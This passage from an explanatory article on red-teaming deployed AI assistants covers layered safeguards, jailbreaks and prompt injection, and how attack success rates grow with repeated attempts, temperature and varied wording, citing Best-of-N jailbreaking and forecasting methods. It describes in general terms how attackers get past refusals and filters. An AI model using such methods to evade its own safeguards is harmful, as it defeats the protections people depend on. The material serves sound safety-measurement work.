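# Adversarial testing of deployed AI assistants: repeated attacks, many languages and the limits of single-attempt tests

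## What is tested and how success is counted

Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around large language models, which are programs that have learned to carry on a conversation from very large amounts of text. The companies forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or fraud, and add safeguards (also called guardrails) meant to stop the assistant from giving that help. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out where it fails. Developers red-team their own assistants before release, and governments and outside researchers test them too.

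The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red pieces for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the practice to computer security, with teams that acted as attackers against classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice lost some of its value in the move to AI, because testers mostly attack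 the model alone, while the public uses it as part of a larger product.

### The parts of an assistant

The model's developer trains it to decline harmful requests. This refusal training is part of the model, so it is present wherever the model is deployed. The operator then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and is normally hidden from the user. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's message before it reaches the model or the response before it reaches the user.

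The operator also controls the accounts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in October 2024 that developers monitor for improper use after release, and that one of them cuts off users who break its policies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Under these safeguards, the model refuses a broader range of requests about computer attacks from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two people who send the same words may get different answers.

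Testing a bare model and testing the product built on it can give very different results. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5, the general release, has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has those safeguards lifted in some areas. On tests of skills such as writing exploits for software flaws, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored roughly the same as Opus 4.8.

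Refusals shift in the same way. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) ran the same prompts with and without an added filter, Jev, and sorted the results into four outcomes: the filter blocked the input, the model refused, the filter blocked the output, or the user got an answer. In one configuration, the filter stopped 517 of the 520 harmful prompts in a standard set before they reached the model. It also stopped 24 harmless prompts, and the model refused three more. A tester who recorded only "refused" or "answered" would have wrongly blamed the model for the 24 harmless prompts that the filter stopped.

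Developers often deliberately test the model without the safeguards used in production. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were run this way, and OpenAI states that they measure only one layer of its protection. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether refusal training worked, but they give a poor estimate of how often a user of the finished product would succeed, because the filters should catch some of the attacks that get past the model. Tests of the whole product can show that attacks failed without showing which part stopped them, and the results may no longer apply if the operator later adjusts a filter.

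Models that anyone can download have no single deployed version to test. Meta distributes filters such as Llama Guard alongside its Llama 4 models, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) warns that deployments may behave differently depending on the system prompt, the safety layers and any further training. A failure rate for "Llama 4" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports these details.

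### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input with which a user, the attacker, gets an assistant to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the assistant reads them during an innocent task and follows them. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss these instructions.

Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. GAO's 2024 report treated a jailbreak as one type of prompt injection. OpenAI splits prompt injection into "direct" attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" attacks, which arrive through third-party content. Anyone comparing two published rates for "prompt injection" has to check who the attacker and the target were in each test.

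An attack can take a single message (single-turn) or several messages in one conversation (multi-turn). Meta built a testing tool that simulates multi-turn conversations with a moderately skilled attacker. Testers who use multi-turn attacks have to state what counts as one attempt, since a ten-message conversation could count as one or ten.

An attack can be fixed or adaptive, whether it uses one turn or several. A fixed attack stays the same whatever the assistant answers, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the answers. A multi-turn attack that follows a script is fixed, and an attacker who sends single messages in fresh conversations can adapt by rewording the message after each refusal.

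OpenAI ran both a fixed test and an adaptive test on Astra. The fixed test used prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. Those older models scored worse than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were aimed at them. A fixed set is easy to repeat and gives every model the same prompts, but it overstates the robustness of any model the prompts were not written to attack. OpenAI tried to correct for part of this bias by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that was not used to produce Astra's training data. In the adaptive test, the attackers could probe the model and adjust their strategy over several turns.

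### One test from request to verdict

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak test in a short notation. The attacker's goal is a request, P, such as one for help building a phishing website, a fake page that collects passwords. The tester applies an attack, τ, to produce a new input, P′ = τ(P), for example by rewording the request or adding text around it. Leaving the request unchanged gives a baseline. The assistant, L, returns a response, R = L(P′). A judge, J, decides whether the response provides the help requested in P and records 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attempt consists of one input and one response to it.

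The judge compares the response with P, the original request, not with the reworded input. If the rewording has turned the request for a phishing site into a request for a lesson on spotting fake emails, the attack has failed even if the response answers the reworded input completely.

The judge may be a person, a rule that searches the response for certain phrases, or another language model. All three make mistakes. For example, a keyword rule in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* classified a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. The tester also has to record the settings, including the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Because of this randomness, an assistant can refuse an input once and answer the same input a minute later.

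The requests need checking as well, because when many of them are innocuous, a high success rate reflects the choice of requests more than the assistant. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large published comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 requests meant to violate major providers' usage policies. Without any attack, these requests "succeeded" 31% of the time on one model and 52% on another. Many were innocuous, such as a question about how adult website subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the ten requests under "Political Activities" would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would not violate it in two.

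### Two ways of counting

Most published tests report an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that despite its name, the ASR is normally the share of goals the attacker reached rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, so a tester can raise it just by allowing more tries at each goal.

The number of tries therefore belongs in the name. ASR@k is the share of test requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. With N requests, and x<sub>ij</sub> equal to 1 if attempt j at request i succeeded and 0 if it failed,

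$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(x_{i1}, x_{i2}, \dots, x_{ik})$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one attempt at that request worked. ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate, which uses one attempt per request.

Suppose a tester has five requests and tries each of them four times:

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |
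| B | fail | fail | success | fail | yes |
| C | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |
| D | success | success | fail | success | yes |
| E | fail | success | fail | fail | yes |

Five of the 20 attempts succeeded, which is 25%. But three of the five requests gave way at some point, so ASR@4 is 60%. A tester who had stopped after the first column would have reported an ASR@1 of 20%, with B and E down as requests that the assistant refuses. (If the four attempts are plain repeats of one input, the 25% estimates the same quantity as that 20%, from more data.)

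The same share of successful attempts can produce different ASR@4 values. If the same five successes had been spread across the requests, one to each, ASR@4 would be 100%. If four had been on D and one on E, it would be 40%. An operator can use the share of attempts to estimate roughly how much of this hostile traffic succeeds, and ASR@4 to see how many of these goals someone could achieve if they were willing to try four times.

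Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two counts. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an older one, both on a Llama 2 model. Their own method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 attempts per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge. The older method got one response per request. The first figure was therefore close to an ASR@392 and the second was an ASR@1, so the two figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given the older method 392 attempts too, using the intermediate versions of the attack that it produces.

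A success rate can also be ambiguous when the attempts are different attacks rather than repeats. If the four columns of the table are four wordings, each tried once on every request, then for 60% of the requests at least one wording works, but the best single wording, the second, works on 40%. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both kinds of figure.

The best single attack matters to someone who wants a reusable tool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked across every domain in the test. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would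 cost more than $14,000. These estimates are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit, and a skilled person could spend less.

A single document can use both ways of counting. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in an internal test of indirect prompt injection, averaged over individual queries, which means that 0.21% succeeded. The same document reports a test with the security company Gray Swan, in which the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed (ASR@15) was 8.5% for Astra, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's two figures are not directly comparable as failure rates, because the first is a share of individual attempts and the second covers 15 attempts. The tests also used different attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

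### Examples and rates

Red-teaming began as a search for failures, which testers described to people who could fix them, rather than as a way to measure success rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red-teamers now increasingly report numbers and use them to claim that one system is safer than another or that a new safeguard has helped. The two activities contribute to each other, since a failure found by hand can become a request in a later test set.

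A single documented failure disproves the claim that an assistant will never give a certain kind of help, however many other requests it refuses. It can also reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to test for. An attack success rate covers only the requests in the test set, so an assistant can resist all of them and still be seriously vulnerable to similar ones. And since a rate usually gives every success the same weight, it doesn't show how bad the worst one was.

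GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an existence proof of this sort. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested the publicly available versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced information that could help someone carry out a violent attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO then confirmed that the information was viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which goes far beyond what a judge does in an ordinary test. The findings give no success rate and no basis for ranking the four products, but they show that the complete assistants failed, including whatever filters and account rules their operators had in place. Safeguards responded in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, and the investigators got past them with common techniques. A tester who stopped at the first such response would have recorded that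 all four assistants resisted the attack.

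## Why a refused request can succeed when it is tried again

A language model writes a response one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the response is complete. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the probability of a response y to an input q as the product of the probabilities of its words:

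$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the word at position t, and y<sub><t</sub> is all the words before it. Refusal training changes these probabilities to make a harmful answer unlikely. The probability usually stays above zero, though, so someone who sends the same input often enough may eventually get a harmful answer.

The temperature setting makes unlikely words more or less likely. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In a simplified case, the first word begins either a refusal, with a probability of 95% at temperature 1, or an answer, with a probability of 5%. The chance of an answer falls to about 0.3% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 19% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely word, so in principle the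 model refuses every time.

The first few words of a response matter most, because all the later ones depend on them. A response will most likely continue as it began, whether with an apology that leads into a refusal or with the start of an answer. A single unlikely word sampled near the start can therefore decide the whole response. The responses that Beyer and colleagues collected are consistent with this. On a scale of harm from 0 to 1, they fell roughly into three groups: refusals (below 0.1), compliant answers that were incomplete or beside the point (0.3 to 0.5), and harmful answers (above 0.5).

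Developers can train a model to return to refusing after it has started to comply. Beyer and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 7B trained this way. One of their attacks aimed to make the first word of the response as unpredictable as possible. When they sampled one response per request, 1% of requests produced a harmful response. When they sampled 50, 55% of requests produced at least one. They suspect that the training had covered only one class of compliant openings and that this attack produced a broader range.

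### Variation at temperature 0

The same input can get different responses even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which they add the terms. Providers also process many users' requests together in batches to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may share a batch with different requests on each run, which changes how the hardware splits up its sums. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab, which found that services' outputs vary mainly because batch sizes change with load.

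The rounding differences are tiny, and most change nothing. But when two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can swap their order, and the rest of the response can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the probabilities moved on several kinds of hardware, and found significant changes for words with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller ones near 0 or 1. Rounding could therefore change the outcome for a request that the model is close to answering, but it should rarely do so for one that the model refuses with near certainty.

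Current commercial models show this variation too. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the wording of a refusal can change without turning it into an answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for changes that mattered by running the same prompts under different batch conditions on three small models. Automatic scoring found 63 candidate changes, but only 17 survived a check by hand, which implies that about 0.16% of the results really changed. Kadadekar also re-ran 55 suspected cases. With the standard software, 22 of them changed label, but none did with software whose calculations don't depend on the batch.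 This evidence suggests that the hardware can turn a refusal into an answer, but only rarely, and that the random draw causes much more of the variation.

### How often the verdict changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 such requests, without any jailbreak, to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model received each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label.

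Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests changed label within the five runs at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. The temperature 0 figure is far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the two measure different things. Larsen counted any change of label in five runs, including a change from refusal to partial compliance. Some of the changes came from inconsistent judging, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 for one of the other models.

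The instability was concentrated in borderline topics. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. This applied to 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material but none of the 15 about self-harm. The 18% to 28% range therefore overstates the share of dangerous requests that sometimes get through, since much of the inconsistency was over whether to reproduce a copyrighted text.

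For Llama 3.1 8B, a single test agreed with the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time, which is good enough for someone who wants to know what the model usually does. But an attacker needs only one success. If the model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the attacker can expect to succeed after about 20 tries.

### The same average, many more successes

In the comparison described earlier, Huang and colleagues compared the success rate from the best of 392 responses with the rate from a single response, and concluded that some sampling settings, such as the temperature, make models more vulnerable. Repetition alone could have produced much of the gap, because a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues followed up with an experiment that separates the effect of the temperature from the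 effect of trying again.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, on the same 100 requests. For each request, they drew 49 responses under each of the 49 settings that Huang and colleagues had used, or about 240,000 responses per model. They also added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, because the original experiment had stopped at 1.0.

On the 13B model, the single-attempt success rate (ASR@1) stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and moved only at the highest temperatures. The success rate over 49 attempts (ASR@49) rose with temperature and with two other settings that widen the range of words the model can choose from. On the 7B model, ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature, so the flat rate on the 13B model isn't a general rule. But the 13B result shows that a tester could raise the temperature, see no change in ASR@1, and miss a large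 increase in a persistent attacker's success rate.

The average can stay flat because the temperature moves different requests in opposite directions. When Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success for each request separately, they found that a higher temperature lowered it for many requests, while it lifted others from practically zero to slightly above zero. An invented example with ten requests shows what that does:

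| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, two easy requests | 100% | 80% |
| Chance per attempt, eight hard requests | 0% | 5% |
| Expected ASR@1 | 20% | 20% |
| Expected ASR@49 | 20% | 94% |

The drop from 100% to 80% makes almost no difference to an attacker who tries 49 times, since at least one attempt is still practically certain to succeed. The rise from 0% to 5% matters much more, because it gives each of those eight requests about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts (the next section gives the formula). In Larsen's tests, similarly, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, even though the labels were least stable there. Larsen suspects that some of the responses at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance.

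In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain repetition. They sent each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues 50 times, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0 and got a success rate of 0.83. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request. Their best method reached 0.88 on Llama 2, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success of elaborate jailbreaks may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new method show that it beats plain repetition.

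The 0.83 isn't a rate of real harm, since many of those 160 requests were innocuous, as described earlier. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. These experiments are good evidence of how repetition works, but they don't measure how often current assistants fail.

### What new wording adds

Repeating an input draws another response from the same probabilities, so it is useless if that wording has practically no chance of success. A slightly different wording changes the probabilities and may have a much better chance.

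Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed how much repeated attempts could matter for the models of the time. Their program sent up to 10,000 versions of a request, making small random changes to its surface that left it readable. People then checked the responses that an automatic judge had flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt with the unchanged text succeeded for 0.6% of 159 requests. The rate was 41% with 100 varied attempts and 78% with 10,000.

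Those figures combine two effects, since the attacker gets more tries and also varies the text. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared 500 varied attempts with 500 plain repeats at temperature 1:

| Model | Varied wording | Plain repeats (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 7% |

At temperature 0, repeating the same request gained very little from extra attempts, as expected when nearly every response is the same. Varying the wording still worked. With 10,000 attempts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore removes most of the randomness from the model's sampling, but an attacker can reintroduce randomness by varying the input.

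Hughes and colleagues found no clear link between the kind of change and the kind of request it worked on. They concluded that the attack depends on variety in general rather than on any particular change. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for testing more than one wording still holds.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tried to separate the two effects with a formula borrowed from physics. It gives the chance that wording a of request b produces an unsafe response at temperature T:

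$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right)$$

The term α<sub>b</sub> is the request's own resistance, which is the same for every wording and temperature. The term η<sub>b,a</sub> is an extra barrier that depends on the wording and shrinks as the temperature rises. Rewording the request replaces this barrier with a new one, while repeating it verbatim does not.

Biroli fitted the formula to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 100 versions of each request and up to 300 responses to each version. At first, repeating a version helped about as much as making a new one. Later the gains from repeating shrank, because the remaining failures were increasingly in versions with high barriers. According to the fitted values, this happened after about 15 repeats for Gemma 2 9B but after only one or two for Llama 3.1 8B. This would explain why plain repeats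 had fallen so far behind by the 500th attempt in the tests by Hughes and colleagues.

The evidence for this model has two weaknesses. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the language model, which only approximates real rewording. Biroli does report that the same structure appeared when the characters of the text were changed. The main judge was also poor. For one of the language models, people agreed with it on only 14% of the responses it flagged as harmful. Biroli's predictions also held up with a stricter judge, so the general pattern may be sound, but the success rates do not measure how often responses were harmful.

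### More responses to each attack

Many published attacks refine an input over many steps and then test the final version with a single response at temperature 0. Beyer and colleagues instead drew many responses at every step, using five existing attack methods and 100 harmful requests on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the same amount of computing, the extra responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. One refinement step took as much computing as drawing 35 to 392 extra responses, depending on the method.

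The extra responses also changed which model looked safer. Under one of the attacks, Gemma 3 1B had an ASR@1 of 20%, compared with 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request, the rate of getting at least one harmful answer was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. A company choosing between these models based on a single-attempt test would pick the one that does worse against persistent attackers.

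Beyer and colleagues also tested how much refining the input helped. Only one of the five methods consistently produced better inputs as it went on, and a second did so to a lesser extent. Where refinement helped, it mainly made refusals rarer. The answers the model did give were no more likely to be highly harmful than before. Some of the success that researchers have credited to refinement may therefore have come from the extra attempts it involves.

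### A success may not repeat

Chance can also make a jailbreak that succeeded once fail the next time. Hughes and colleagues took the text inputs that had worked and sent each one again 100 times. At temperature 1, the inputs produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, each input tended to either succeed or fail consistently.

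Part of this is a selection effect. The program stopped at the first success, and an input with a modest chance of working can be the first to succeed through luck. Its chance of working is still only modest when someone sends it again. The more attempts an attacker makes before the first success, the less we can infer from that success about how well the final input works.

Monteuuis and colleagues make the same complaint about published jailbreaks. They describe one that worked in only five of ten attempts against the model it was optimised on, despite a reported success rate of 80% elsewhere. They propose counting an attack as successful only if it produces several verdicts of "harmful" in a row. Across four attack methods and five open models, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten such verdicts instead of one.

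Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that this drop came entirely from randomness in the judge. It disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so that the judge always gave the same verdict on the same response. At a judge temperature of 1 the drop was much larger, and one attack fell from 86% to 32%. The experiment is a good argument for keeping the judge's settings fixed, but it doesn't directly prove that the attacks were unreliable. The resending test by Hughes and colleagues is better evidence that the attacks themselves often fail on a second try.

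One success is therefore weak evidence of how often an input works. An input that works 90% of the time and one that works 5% of the time can both succeed on the first attempt. A tester can tell them apart only by sending each one many times.

Developers can have trouble reproducing a reported jailbreak that works only some of the time. If an input works 30% of the time, a single try will be refused 70% of the time, and five tries will all be refused about 17% of the time. A developer who closes the report after a few refusals may leave a working jailbreak in place.

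## How risk grows with the number of attempts

Suppose an attacker sends the same request to an assistant again and again, each time in a new conversation, and every attempt has the same chance p of success. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The attacker succeeds in every other case, so

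$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 50% in 69, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. If a safeguard cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. That may deter someone who types each message by hand, but probably not someone who uses a program to send them.

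In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single attempt can miss. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one attempt per request, their judge model counted no successes. With 100 attempts per request, at an ordinary temperature, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. If all 50 requests had the same chance p of success on each attempt, a p of 0.7% would explain the judge's result. But some mixtures of easy and hard requests would also explain it, and they lead to very different forecasts.

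### Three assistants with the same score

When requests differ, each request i has its own chance of success p<sub>i</sub>, and the expected ASR@k is the average of the formula over all N requests:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For k = 1 this is just the average of the p<sub>i</sub>. It is tempting to put that average into the original formula and read off the risk for 100 attempts. Three invented assistants, all with an ASR@1 of 1%, show why this goes wrong:

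- "Even" has a p of 1% for every request.
- "All-or-nothing" always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the others.
- "Mixed" has a different p for each request, spread out according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9.

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how probabilities vary. Its parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β), which is 1% here. Slightly more than half of Mixed's requests have a p below one in 10,000, and about 18% have a p above 1%.

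| | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| All-or-nothing | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mixed | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |

A single-attempt test can't tell these assistants apart, even if the tester draws a million different requests, because about 1% of the requests succeed on each one. Trying the successful requests a second time would distinguish the assistants, because the second attempt would succeed 1% of the time on Even, 10% on Mixed and always on All-or-nothing.

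For a given ASR@1, Even has the highest possible ASR@k and All-or-nothing the lowest. The more the successes are concentrated on a few easy requests, the less an attacker gains from repeated attempts. We can therefore infer little from a published rate about the rate for a different number of attempts. For example, OpenAI reported an ASR@15 of 8.5% for prompt injection against GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent, the ASR@1 could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and the ASR@100 anywhere from 8.5% to 45%.

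### Why the average rises slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed a puzzle in the data from the tests by Hughes and colleagues. For any one request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially: each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. But the average over all 159 requests improved much more slowly, roughly as a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests that have resisted every attempt by the same factor. (Schaeffer and colleagues worked with the negative logarithm of the ASR, which is nearly equal to this share once most requests have given way.)

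This happens because the easy requests succeed early, leaving increasingly hard ones. On Mixed, 78% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts. Reducing that share to 50% would take almost 10,000 attempts, because many of the remaining requests have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law for large k if the density of requests near p = 0 also follows a power law. They proved the converse under mild conditions. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very hard requests. Every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

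The attack success rate after thousands of attempts depends mainly on requests that almost never succeed on a single attempt, and the success probabilities of these requests are the hardest to measure. If a request fails 100 times out of 100, its probability of success per attempt could be zero, or it could be one in a thousand.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER to forecast the success rate for large numbers of attempts from a smaller test. The tester sends n attempts at each request and counts the successes. The method then finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. For a request with s successes, the probability of the count is

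$$P(s \mid n,\alpha,\beta) = \binom{n}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\;n-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This step takes account of the uncertainty in each count. A request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as evidence for a low p, but not as proof that p is zero.

If the p values do follow a Beta distribution, the share of requests that resist all k attempts is close to C × k<sup>−α</sup> for large k, where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The tester already knows this share for n attempts. Dividing one share by the other removes C and leaves the forecast:

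$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The parameter α describes how many requests are close to unbreakable. When α is small, there are many of them, and the share still resisting shrinks slowly. When α is large, there are few, and it shrinks quickly. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but this is what their formula implies.)

Suppose a test finds an ASR@100 of 40% and an α of 0.3. After 100 attempts, no attack has succeeded on 60% of the requests. Raising the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies this share by (1/10)<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 0.5, which leaves 30%. The forecast ASR@1,000 is therefore about 70%. It would be 52% with an α of 0.1 and 94% with an α of 1.

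Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, so they knew the true ASR@1,000, and then forecast it using only 100 attempts per request. SABER was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline method, which takes the observed share of successes as each request's exact p. The baseline usually forecasts too little risk because it treats every request with no successes as permanently safe. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and SABER forecast 89.4% while the baseline forecast 77.2%.

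SABER also tended to underestimate risk, and its largest error was about six points. The Beta distribution fitted the counts acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, more requests than expected had almost no successes or almost no failures. SABER's forecasts for those three were off by about three points on average, compared with about 1.2 for the other nine, and included the six-point error. They were still much closer than the baseline's, which missed by about 12 points on the same three.

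The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate that one attack would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of the requests. The true number was 484. For another attack, they estimated 382, and the true number was 320.

Earlier forecasts usually drew a straight line through the success rates on a logarithmic plot. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly with little data. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line can predict a success rate above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues also fitted a Beta distribution to the counts, which gave more accurate forecasts than the line.

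Both teams also studied how to divide a limited number of attempts among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Kazdan and colleagues gave further attempts to the requests with the fewest successes so far, because the forecast changes little if an easy request has a p of 25% rather than 75%. Both methods need more than one attempt per request, but not thousands.

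### Attacks that change places

The attack that works best on one attempt may not stay best over many, because success rates rise at different speeds. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. In one, a model trained for the task wrote text to add to the request, and in the other, letters in the request were changed at random. The trained attacker had the higher ASR@1, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the trained attacker had succeeded on 75% of the requests and the random changes on 93%.

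The fitted distributions explain the reversal. They imply an average p of about 27% for the trained attacker and 15% for the random changes. But the trained attacker's α was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the random changes, so it left many more requests with almost no chance of success. It would be better than the random changes for someone with one attempt but worse for someone with 50. The ranking of models can also reverse as attempts increase, as it did for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B in the tests by Beyer and colleagues.

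Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when both had the same limit on responses. On the model Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while one that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32% with one response. When both had up to five, the story attack reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one. Like the earlier comparison of 392 attempts with one, this result shows that a ranking of attacks means little without the number of attempts each was allowed.

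The meaning of k can also vary. Monteuuis and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in which k is the number of "harmful" verdicts required, so the success rate falls as k grows.

### From a test to a whole deployment

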